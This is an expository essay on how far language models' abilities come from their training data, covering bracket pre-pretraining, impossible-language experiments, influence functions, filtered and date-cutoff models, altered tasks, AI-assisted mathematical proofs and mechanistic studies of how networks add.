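An intermediate test is to train the network first on data generated by a program instead of human text, and then see how fast it learns language. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, call this first stage pre-pretraining. They used strings of brackets because one pair can open and close inside another, as clauses do in grammar. In "The dog that the cat chased barked", the reader has to remember "the dog" until the clause about the cat ends. In the version that worked best, every bracket has a partner but different kinds of bracket may cross, as in "([{])}".

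A transformer with about a billion weights was trained on 1.63 billion tokens of web text. A second was trained on about 30 million tokens of brackets before the web text, and it reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33 per cent fewer. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of ordinary text.

Hu and colleagues also checked, on a smaller model, whether any warm-up would have had this effect. Random strings and strings whose second half copied the first both left the model worse off than no warm-up. Strings that matched the brackets' short-range statistics, but not the rule that every bracket needs a partner, helped less than actual bracket strings. Too much training on brackets was also harmful. The researchers later removed half of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between positions. The model did better when they kept the heads that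 had mattered most for brackets than when they kept a random half, so it seems to have reused mechanisms it learned during the warm-up.

Later work has tried richer artificial data. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes 500 steps of training on strings that imitate the sentence structures of Chomsky's linguistic theory. In one run, the model then reached the same loss as a model without this training in 35 per cent fewer steps. Training on plain brackets gave a similar figure, so the linguistic detail may add little, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly. *Logic Before Language* (2026) used logical derivations followed by 100 billion tokens of text, far more than Hu and colleagues used. The early training left differences between the model's layers that lasted to the end of that run. But 100 billion tokens is a small fraction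 of the 5.9 trillion behind Olmo 3, so these results don't show that a large commercial model would save a third of its text.

These experiments count against the idea that a transformer starts out with a working procedure for nested structure, because training on brackets should then have done little to speed up language learning. They also show that the network can learn part of what it needs for language without copying anyone's sentences. But people chose the bracket rules for their likeness to grammar, so the program that generated the brackets still contained some human knowledge. And a model trained only on brackets can learn English faster, but it can't yet use English.

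### Languages that people supposedly cannot learn

A network's design can also make some patterns easier to learn than others. Researchers call this an inductive bias. In 2023, Noam Chomsky and two colleagues claimed that language models have no bias towards human language and are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". In this debate, an impossible language is one that no child could learn as a first language. The standard example is a language whose grammar depends on counting words, which no known human language requires.

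If the claim is right, a model's grammar doesn't come from any special fit between the transformer design and human language. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They trained GPT-2 small, a transformer OpenAI released in 2019, from random weights on English and on altered versions of the same text. Some versions scrambled or reversed the words, and others moved a verb's ending four words to the right. The researchers measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

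English had the lowest perplexity throughout. Random scrambling was the hardest to learn, followed by fixed scrambles that depended on sentence length. Scrambling within short stretches did less harm, and the counting rules made very little difference. In a closer test, however, the model predicted the verb's ending more confidently when it came right after the verb. Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 is biased towards using nearby words to predict the next one.

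*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) objects that the hard languages are just more complex or random. This is true of random scrambling. Ten different words can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so a random order can add as much as 22 bits of uncertainty to a ten-word sentence, which no learner could remove. But if the scramble is fixed, a learner that knew the rule could do as well on the scrambled text as on the original. GPT-2's difficulty with fixed scrambles therefore reflects a bias, though perhaps only one against complicated rules.

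In *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, Hunter (2024) identifies a separate flaw in the counting test. Kallini and colleagues compared "He clean s his very messy bookshelf" with "He clean his very messy bookshelf s". The ending in the second sentence follows a counting rule, but it is also further from the verb, so either fact could explain the difference in results. Hunter proposes comparing two rules that both separate the ending from the verb. One puts it four words after the verb, as in "He clean it with a big s red broom", and the other puts it after the verb's object, as in "He clean it s with a big red broom". Human grammars use rules of the second kind, which refer to phrases rather than word counts.

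Two studies in 2025 repeated the experiment in more languages and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 small on 12 languages and found that 11 were easier to learn than all their altered versions at every point they measured. The exception was Italian, which was about as hard as a version with each pair of neighbouring tokens swapped. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, made 54 comparisons across nine languages. The natural version was easier in 28 of them, close to the 27 expected by chance.

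The disagreement is narrower than these totals suggest. Both teams swapped neighbouring tokens, and the natural version did better in 11 of 12 languages for Yang and colleagues and in eight of nine for Ziv and colleagues. They disagreed about reversing whole sentences, where Ziv and colleagues found no preference for the natural order in seven of nine languages. The teams split text into tokens differently and used different training settings, which Ziv and colleagues acknowledge could have changed the results. If such choices can reverse the outcome, any bias against backwards sentences must be weak.

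In both studies, no clear line separated natural languages from altered ones. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary Russian, Turkish and Arabic were all harder for GPT-2 than English with its words scrambled in groups of three.

Larger models may be even less sensitive to word order. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Makes It Possible* that moving verb endings by four words raised GPT-2's perplexity by 33 per cent, and raised that of a model with 14 billion weights by only 1.2 per cent. But the larger model had trained on about 18 trillion tokens before it saw the altered text. It could use its knowledge of English to work out the rule, so the result is weak evidence of what the design alone favours.

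It is also uncertain whether humans can learn "impossible" languages, whose rules break the supposed principles of human language. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes an early experiment in which researchers taught Berber and an invented language with some impossible rules to Christopher, a man with a remarkable gift for languages. He failed to learn the impossible rules, but, as *Language Re-generation* (2026) points out, he was only one person. In a later study, adults learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian, according to *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply by co-authors of Kallini. Those adults may have treated the rules as a puzzle, and raising a child on such a language to find out would be deeply unethical.

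According to the same reply, the biases useful for language may be soft and general rather than specific to grammar. This proposal fits the evidence better than a built-in grammar or a design with no preferences. A bias towards nearby words would help with many kinds of sequence, and GPT-2 still had to learn all its English from text.

### Skills that animals are born with

Some animals have complex skills almost from birth. A foal can walk within hours, which leaves little time for trial and error. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that much animal behaviour comes from wiring that the genome specifies, and that artificial networks depend far more on learning. The genome is too small to list every connection in a large brain, so it has to contain rules for growing them.

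*Deep Randomized Neural Networks* (2020) quotes Gaier and Ha as saying that "precocial behaviors evolved in nature" inspired their work. These are behaviors that some animals can perform soon after birth. A foal's ability to walk is innate, but it took generations of selection to produce. Engineers chose the transformer because it learns well from data, and no comparable process has prepared it to do anything in particular before training.

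Human language is a less clear case. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an undated opinion page on a Wellesley College website, estimates that a child hears at most 105 million words by age four, and probably far fewer. Olmo 3 trained on more than 50,000 times as many tokens. The page argues that children inherit an ability to learn languages, not stored knowledge of a particular language. One of its reasons is that genes do not differ according to the language a child will speak.

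Its other argument is that the human genome, at about 700 megabytes, is too small to hold a useful language model. This is true of a model with 32 billion weights, which takes up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. But GPT-2 small would need only about 230 megabytes, so size alone doesn't rule out some inherited knowledge of language. The genome also has to describe the rest of the body, which leaves less room for such knowledge.

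## Tracing, withholding and altering the training examples

A transformer has to learn English from text, but this doesn't show how any particular ability depends on that text. When a model answers a question correctly, its training data may have contained the answer, a method for finding it, or neither. To find out which, researchers can look for relevant examples in that data, train a model without them, or change the task so that memorized answers are wrong.

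### Searching the training text

The simplest check is to search the training data for the question and its answer. Anyone can do this for Olmo 3, because its developers released the data, but most companies keep theirs private.

A test is contaminated if its problems or answers appear in the training data, since a high score may then reflect memorization. Auditors often look for n-grams, runs of n consecutive words, that the test and the training text share. Suppose a test includes the words "Anna has 27 apples and buys 58 more". With n = 8, a search would find any page that copied this sentence. It would miss "Ben had 27 pears and then picked another 58", although a model that had memorized the answer to Ben's problem could reuse it for Anna's. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues note in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) that such searches miss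 rephrased test questions, which can still affect scores.

A match doesn't prove that the model relied on it either. A model that saw a sum once among trillions of tokens may have retained nothing from it and calculated the answer instead. A match therefore makes a score hard to interpret, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. If a search finds no match, that rules out only word-for-word copying.

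### Estimating a document's influence

A more direct way to learn whether a document mattered would be to remove it, train the model again and compare the results. Doing this for millions of documents would cost far too much, so researchers estimate the effect with influence functions. The influence of a document on an answer is the rate at which the answer's log-probability, or some other chosen measure, would change if training gave the document slightly more weight. In symbols,

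I_f(x) = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x, θ*)

Here θ* is the trained weights and L(x, θ*) is the loss on document x. The gradient ∇L lists how that loss changes with each weight. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the trained weights, and its inverse converts the document's gradient into the shift the document would cause in those weights. The chosen measure of the answer is f, and ∇f lists how it changes with each weight.

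Suppose a model has only one parameter, with ∇L = −0.4, H = 2 and ∇f = 0.5. The influence is −0.5 × ½ × (−0.4) = 0.1, so giving the document more weight in training makes the answer more likely. Removing one document from a set of N lowers its weight by 1/N, which would lower the answer's log-probability by about 0.1/N. When N is in the millions, the effect of a single document is usually tiny.

For a model with 7 billion weights, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training ended at a unique lowest point of the loss, which is not true of neural networks. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how models learn grammar, therefore treats the score as a measure of how the trained model responds to extra weight on a training sentence. The score does not directly predict what would happen if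 someone retrained the model without that sentence.

### Documents behind facts and documents behind methods

Ruis and colleagues used influence functions to compare how language models recall facts with how they do simple mathematics. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, that were pretrained on the same data. For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on its answers to 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved doing two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line, or solving a simple equation.

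The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 per cent of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger. Among the reasoning questions, the researchers found an answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a keyword search found answers to steps of the calculation in documents outside the top 500, so the scarcity of answers among the influential documents was not just because they were missing from the sample.

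The documents that influenced answers to reasoning questions tended to show a method. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 documents included code or mathematics for calculating a slope, (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). A document that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to have a similar influence when the numbers were different. For factual questions, each answer depended mostly on a different set of documents.

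Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models combined methods from many documents rather than looking up solutions. If they are right, the models learned procedures that people had already written down and did not discover them for themselves, like the pupil who learned column addition from a teacher.

The 5 million documents were only a sample, so it may have missed rare documents that mattered most for reasoning. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the documents they found were so relevant. They also tried control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning, and the pattern mostly disappeared. Their account fits less well with the larger model, where the top documents carried a greater share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts. A model that draws broadly on many documents to reason should show the reverse. The study also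 left out fine-tuning data, which in a model such as Olmo 3 includes a great many worked solutions.

Influence scores are also estimates that need checking. Ruis and colleagues removed the most influential examples from a fine-tuning set, retrained a model and found that its accuracy fell more than when they removed examples at random. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, extended this kind of check to pretraining. They trained small models on controlled selections of text and tested three ways of approximating influence, on grammar and on factual knowledge. High-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question. A high rank is therefore a good reason to examine a document as a possible source of an ability, but isn't enough to show that the model learned the ability from it.

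A text's influence also depends on when in training the model sees it. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) measured how far different texts moved a model towards its final state, without reference to any particular question. Scientific and technical text became more important later in training, so the same page of mathematics may contribute more to a model that already reads well than to one that has just started training.

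### Leaving a subject out

Researchers can avoid these approximations by training a new model without the examples. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for safety reasons. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, so they tested whether filtering the pretraining data could prevent such a model from learning information related to biological weapons. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. The researchers repeated a little of the remaining text so that the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one.

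In a test that scored each possible answer separately, models trained without documents on a subject did no better than chance on that subject. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop. The removed documents were therefore necessary for knowledge of that subject but not for the other abilities.

The researchers also tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, but the models resisted as many as 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. By contrast, several hundred steps or fewer can undo earlier methods that try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it. Relearning speed is useful evidence because a model that recovers an ability within a few steps probably still had most of it.

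The filtered models lacked the facts but could still find answers in a passage. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, with help from another model. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract.

A badly designed test can make a model look knowledgeable even after the relevant documents have been removed from its training data. On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest of the four options scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

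The filtered models' failures are weak evidence about whether a model can work things out for itself, because many of the questions were about the results of particular experiments. Like the foreign word for "desk", these are things no one could derive from general knowledge.

The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner had earlier proposed keeping an AI system away from human talk about consciousness, then seeing whether it raised the idea from its own experience. Ordinary pretraining spoils this test because human text is full of such talk. Filtering it out would be much harder than filtering out technical biology, since words such as "feel" and "dream" appear in all kinds of text.

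### Models that stop at a date

Another way to withhold knowledge is to train a model only on text from before a certain date. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and describes some of the others, including the Ranke-4B family, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a similar model for classical Chinese. If a model has learned nothing from after its cutoff, any later discovery could be used to test it.

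Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They call such models contamination-free by construction, but their own results show that some later information got in. A smaller version of talkie had learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president in 1936, and the larger one had learned something about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in through a modern introduction to an old book or a modern document with the wrong date.

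In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) also removed library stamps, web addresses and editorial credits from their text. Fine-tuning can introduce modern material too, so they built the model's example answers from the words of old documents, although Claude, a modern model, helped to write some of the questions.

They then checked the cutoff by measuring how surprising the model found descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The measure was

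bits per byte = loss on the description / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

The historical models' surprise was higher for events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's surprise changed little across the period. This shows that the cutoff affects how well a model predicts later events, but it doesn't rule out that some later text got into the training data. Vocabulary and subject matter also drift over time, which could make later events more surprising regardless of the cutoff. The rise in talkie's surprise was especially marked for events in the 1950s and 1960s, decades after its training text ended.

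Levine and colleagues used talkie to test whether a model could learn something its training text did not contain. They gave it programming problems in Python, which first appeared in 1991, and included a few randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples. They counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct. Models trained on old text did far worse than similar models trained on the web, but improved slowly with more training. The correct programs from the old-text models were all either a single simple line or a small change to an example.

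In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote a decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That may be right, but a model might also make a one-character change like this by chance in 100 attempts. And because the prompt contained working Python, the result shows that the model could adapt a demonstration, not that it could invent programming.

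They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation. The two did similarly well on basic language understanding and working with numbers, so these abilities don't seem to need anything specific to the modern web. The model trained on older text did worse on tests of knowledge, but leaving out questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

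Poor scanning may explain part of the rest. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that models learned only 30 per cent as efficiently from conventional machine transcriptions of old text as from human ones. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. A historical model may therefore fail because its text was garbled rather than because an essential example was missing.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be impressive if the researchers could rule out leaks of later text, but failure would mean much less at present, because talkie was trained on less than 1 per cent as much text as DeepSeek's latest models and would probably struggle with the physics of its own day.

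### Familiar tasks under changed rules

Removing examples from pretraining is expensive, and few researchers can do it for the largest models. A cheaper test is to leave the model as it is and change the rules of a familiar task, such as by asking for addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and each column is worth nine times the one to its right. To add 27 and 58, the model must first add 7 and 8, which makes one nine with six left over, so the last digit is 6 and the 1 carries. The next column is 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, so the correct answer is 86, while a model that recalls the base-10 sum will output 85.

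Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested language models of the time on this and ten other altered tasks. GPT-4 was close to perfect at adding two-digit numbers in base 10 but much less accurate in base 9. To check that it understood the new rule, the researchers also asked simpler questions, such as which number comes next (in base 9, 60 comes after 58). The models tended to do better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11.

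The fall in accuracy suggests that some of GPT-4's skill in base 10 depended on practice with base 10, but it does not show that the model was only reciting. GPT-4 still did better than a model that knew only base-10 sums would have, and people who understand carrying also make mistakes in base 9. The experiment tested models that had not been trained to reason in long chains, as later ones were, so its scores can't be used to judge current models.

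Changing the names in a problem is a similar test. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with 20 billion weights compared pairs of rival scientific explanations and had to identify the one that reinterpreted existing ideas. Three pairs came from the history of science, and the researchers invented two more. In one version, they replaced every identifying name but kept the figures for how well each explanation fitted the data. In another, they removed those figures too. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. Guessing would give 50%.

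| Pair | Names shown | Names changed | Names changed, figures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67 | 42 | 50 |
| Einstein's relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100 | 50 | 42 |
| Two invented pairs | 83 | 25 | 38 |
| All 60 trials | 87 | 48 | 53 |

According to the paper, the model behaved as though it was recalling, not judging. The total scores fit this interpretation, but the model did much better with the names in place even for the invented pairs, which it could not have read about. Names may help by carrying meaning as well as by bringing back a known story. The pair involving Einstein is also hard to interpret, since the model may have recognised it in disguise or judged it correctly. With only 12 trials for each pair, none of these patterns is very secure.

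### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, the successor to Chollet's visual puzzles, gives a system even less that is familiar. It puts the system in a series of small games without explaining the rules or the goal. The system has to work out the goal by trying actions and noticing what happens. People can solve all the games. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score at its release in March 2026 was 0.5 per cent (*ARC-AGI-3*).

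By September, the foundation had reported two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. The lower score used the foundation's standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike. The higher one used a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing context, meaning the text and other information available to the model as it plays.

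Since the model was the same, the 37-point difference between these scores came from the software around it, not from anything extra the model learned. The standard score is the right one for comparing the abilities of different models, but the higher score may matter more to someone deciding what a finished product can do. If the difference comes from good handling of earlier moves, then part of the whole system's ability is built in, because engineers designed that handling.

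Both scores are strong evidence against recall of stored solutions, because a system has to discover how each game works by playing it. They are weaker evidence that the model can cope with anything unfamiliar. Developers have known the test's format since its release and could have trained their models on similar games. Practice on thousands of similar games would not give a model the answers, but it would help a good deal with how to explore.

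### Open problems in mathematics

When a model solves a problem that no one has solved before, it can't have copied the answer. This makes open problems attractive as tests, provided they really are open. A problem listed as unsolved sometimes turns out to have a solution in an obscure paper, which might have been in the model's training data.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and AI systems have now solved some of them. One is number 1196 on a standard list, which Erdős posed with András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi in 1966. The problem concerns primitive sets, in which no number divides another. The set {6, 10, 15} is primitive, but {3, 6, 10} is not, because 3 divides 6. The conjecture was that if all the numbers in a primitive set are large, the sum of 1/(a log a) over every number a in the set cannot be much more than 1, and that any excess shrinks to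 zero as the smallest number grows.

GPT-5.4 Pro produced a proof in 2026 without human guidance during the run. The proof uses the von Mangoldt function Λ, which equals log p when a number is a power of the prime p and 0 otherwise. The values of Λ at all the divisors of a number n add up to log n. For 12, the divisors 2, 3 and 4 contribute log 2, log 3 and log 2, which add up to log 12. The proof uses the values of Λ as weights in a Markov chain, a process that moves at random from one number to another.

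Mathematicians had long known both tools. Jared Lichtman, who had worked on the problem for years, said he was surprised that the proof avoided a step implicit in work on the subject since a 1935 paper by Erdős. He, Terence Tao and others then used the method to prove several further results. This is good evidence that the model did not find the complete argument in its training data. One can still say that the proof is clever but not original, because it combines existing concepts without introducing a new one.

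Success on a single problem may also reflect selection. If people try a model on hundreds of problems and report only the ones it solves, those may be the ones that happened to suit it. Choosing the problem in advance avoids this. The best-known candidate was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He posted the proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he did not publish a human-readable version because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of a file, but people still have to check that the statement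 is the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported five days later that the volunteer communities behind Lean and its mathematical library had verified the proof.

This result is much harder to explain by selection, as Yudkowsky argued in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, but it is less clear evidence of what Claude can do alone. The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler area of mathematics. One of Stepanov's techniques does not work with whole numbers, so Alpöge looked for a substitute and settled on a chain of transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be and, by Alpöge's account, far outpaced him near the end. The proof therefore drew on Alpöge's ability, Claude's ability and the earlier work that both had learned from.

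### Byrnes's criterion

These successes might not persuade Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thinks that language models struggle when they depart from their training data. A correspondent told him about a coding agent that had developed an analysis from a vague request and reached conclusions that no one knew. Byrnes replied that a result does not depart from the data in the sense that matters if another person can understand it as soon as they read it, even if it is new to them.

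He compared such results to imagining a pink microphone falling into a stadium full of rabbits. No one has seen this happen, but anyone can picture it because it combines familiar things. Someone new to linear algebra, by contrast, can't understand a textbook on first reading and needs days or weeks to absorb the new ideas. For Byrnes, a real departure would require a model to build up unfamiliar ideas like these. His clearest example is a thought experiment in which models would have to develop all of science and technology in a sealed data centre.

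Byrnes's criterion does identify something that a simple test of novelty misses, because it requires new concepts, not just new conclusions. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), a theoretical paper, defines a discovery as a true statement absent from the training data. By that definition, the answer to almost any new ten-digit sum is a discovery, although a pocket calculator can produce it.

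But speed of understanding is a poor measure of how new a concept is. It depends on the reader, since a specialist may follow in an hour what would take a student a year. Many human ideas were also hard to find but are easy to follow now. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by showing that if you multiply any finite list of primes together and add 1, the result has a prime factor that is not on the list. A bright teenager can understand this in minutes. If the proof doesn't count as a departure from what people already knew, the criterion excludes a good deal of human originality too.

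The criterion also doesn't settle how to classify results that are hard to read. Byrnes says that an easily understood result is not a departure, but this doesn't imply that an obscure one is. A 250,000-page proof might contain deep new concepts or only many routine steps. Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify his proof drastically. If they eventually reduce it to something a number theorist can absorb in an afternoon, it would fail the criterion, even though the way Claude found it would not have changed.

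Without fixed terms, a sceptic could reclassify each success after the event. Any result looks readable once people have understood it, and the sceptic could wait for an explanation of the rest. Success on ARC-AGI-3 would never count, because people quickly understand the games.

To test Byrnes's claim, judges could choose in advance the readers, the time allowed and a set of questions that show whether a reader has understood. They could then give the same readers the machine results and, with the authors' names removed, important human discoveries from the same field. If the human discoveries took weeks to absorb and the machine results took an hour, Byrnes would have evidence for a difference. If both took about the same time, reading time would give no reason to treat the machine's work as closer to its data.

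Such a test would still measure what the model writes, not how well it understands it. Byrnes's example of linear algebra suggests a more direct experiment that tests whether a model can build on a concept it has introduced. Researchers could give one copy of a model its own earlier notes, withhold them from another copy, and compare the two on a series of related problems. If the copy with the notes solved problems that the other could not, and kept improving as the notes grew, the model would be accumulating ideas. If its progress stopped whenever people stopped supplying new ideas, that would support Byrnes's view.

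## Looking inside for stored answers or a general procedure

A system that gets every two-digit sum right may be calculating, or it may be looking up stored answers as Block's table machine does. Researchers often can't tell which from its answers alone. If the system is a neural network, they can also examine its mechanism directly, because they can record and change every number it computes. This work is called mechanistic interpretability.

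### Finding the working parts and changing them

Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each position separately. An MLP is made up of neurons, and a neuron's activation is the number it produces for a given input.

To find the parts that matter for arithmetic, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used a technique called activation patching. Take the problem "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158. The researchers ran a model on an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved its activations. They then ran it on the subtraction but replaced the output of one part with the saved value. If that part matters, the model should become less likely to answer 158 and more likely to answer 38. They measured the effect as

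E = ½ · [ (P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158) ]

P is a probability before the replacement and P\* is the probability after it. Suppose the probability of 158 falls from 0.8 to 0.4 and the probability of 38 rises from 0.01 to 0.03. Then E = ½ · (2 + 1) = 1.5. A part that plays no role scores 0.

The parts with high scores form a circuit. To check whether the circuit is enough, researchers set each part outside it to that part's average activation over many problems, which removes its information about the current problem. If the model still answers correctly, the circuit performs most of the computation.

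Researchers still have to find out what the circuit computes. An activation might be high whenever the answer ends in 8, but the network might not use this information. The evidence that it does is much stronger if researchers change the activation to the value it has for answers ending in 5, and the model's answer then ends in 5.

### A network that adds by rotation

The most complete example is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained a very small transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and tested it on the rest.

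The model soon got all its training sums right but still failed on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. Its input layer turns each number a into the cosine and sine of an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. With k = 1, this places the numbers around a dial with 113 marks, much like the circles that Zhong and Andreas found. Adding two numbers again means turning through two angles, and a turn past the top of the dial takes care of the return to 0 after 112. The middle of the network combines the angles with two standard identities:

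cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb)

The output layer then scores every possible answer c with a third:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) · sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the remaining angle is then a whole number of turns.

For example, 60 + 80 is 140, which is 27 modulo 113. With k = 1, the wrong answer 28 scores 0.998, barely below the score of 1 for 27. The network used five dials, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added their scores. A wrong answer may score well on one dial but not on all five. On the k = 14 dial, 35 also scores 0.998, but if all five dials count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

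If this account is correct, the network should need these five frequencies and no others. When the researchers removed any one of them from the output scores, the loss rose sharply, and when they removed everything else, it fell by 70 per cent. They also blocked the ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, through which the MLP passes the sum to the output, and the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 for random guessing.

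Knowing the procedure also let them look for it in earlier versions of the network. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. Over the next 8,000, it built the rotation procedure, but its loss on unseen pairs barely changed because the stored answers were still interfering. The stored answers then faded and its accuracy jumped. Training included weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, which favours the rotation procedure because it needs less weight than the stored answers. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never switched from stored answers to the procedure. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise treats memorising and generalising as two circuits in one network.

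Someone who tested the network on new sums after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had only memorised the answers, even though the procedure was already in its weights. So failure on new problems doesn't prove that a network lacks a general procedure.

### Learned answers and a method that no one supplied

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on pairs of numbers and their sums. None of the examples contained an angle, a cosine or any other step of the method, so the network developed the procedure during training rather than copying it from the examples.

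The same ability can thus be copied in one sense and the system's own in another. The network copied the answers in its training set, but it found for itself the method that lets it do the other 70 per cent of the sums. Anyone making a claim about an ability's origin should therefore state whether they mean the answers or the method.

The network found a procedure but did not invent one that is new to the world, since people have known these identities for centuries. People also chose the network's design and the weight decay. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes designs that restrict how a network can store answers, in the hope that the network will skip the memorising stage. The more such a design narrows the network's options, the more of the procedure its designers have built in.

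Rotation also appears outside Nanda's transformer. According to *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), a network that generates images also learned modular addition after a delay and used the same identities.

### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic along with thousands of other things, and their circuits for it are much messier. Nikankin and colleagues studied four models with 6 to 70 billion weights, using numbers short enough to be single tokens. In Llama3-8B, they found an arithmetic circuit that scored 0.96 on a scale where the whole model scores 1 and a model with every part averaged out scores 0. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough.

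Most of these neurons followed narrow rules. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and made every answer in that range a little more likely. Others responded when the first number was even, or when it fell within a certain range. Many such rules together can make 158 the most likely answer to 226 − 68, even though no single rule determines it.

The researchers tested this by switching off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy, initially about 95 per cent, fell by an average of 29 points on problems where the rule applied and by less on other problems. For a particular problem, switching off the neurons that most closely followed the applicable rules made the model do much worse than switching off the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply.

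Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised sums. These rules can produce answers that the model has never seen, but there is no reason to expect them to work for numbers of every length. The rules built up gradually during training. In saved versions of one model, Pythia-6.9B, the researchers found no earlier mechanism that the rules had replaced, unlike in the modular-addition network.

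Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models and a close relative of a third, and reached a different conclusion. They found that the models represent a number as a position on a line and on four dials that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add 27 and 58, for example, the dial that repeats every 10 starts at 7 and turns 8 more places, passing 0 and stopping at 5, the last digit of 85.

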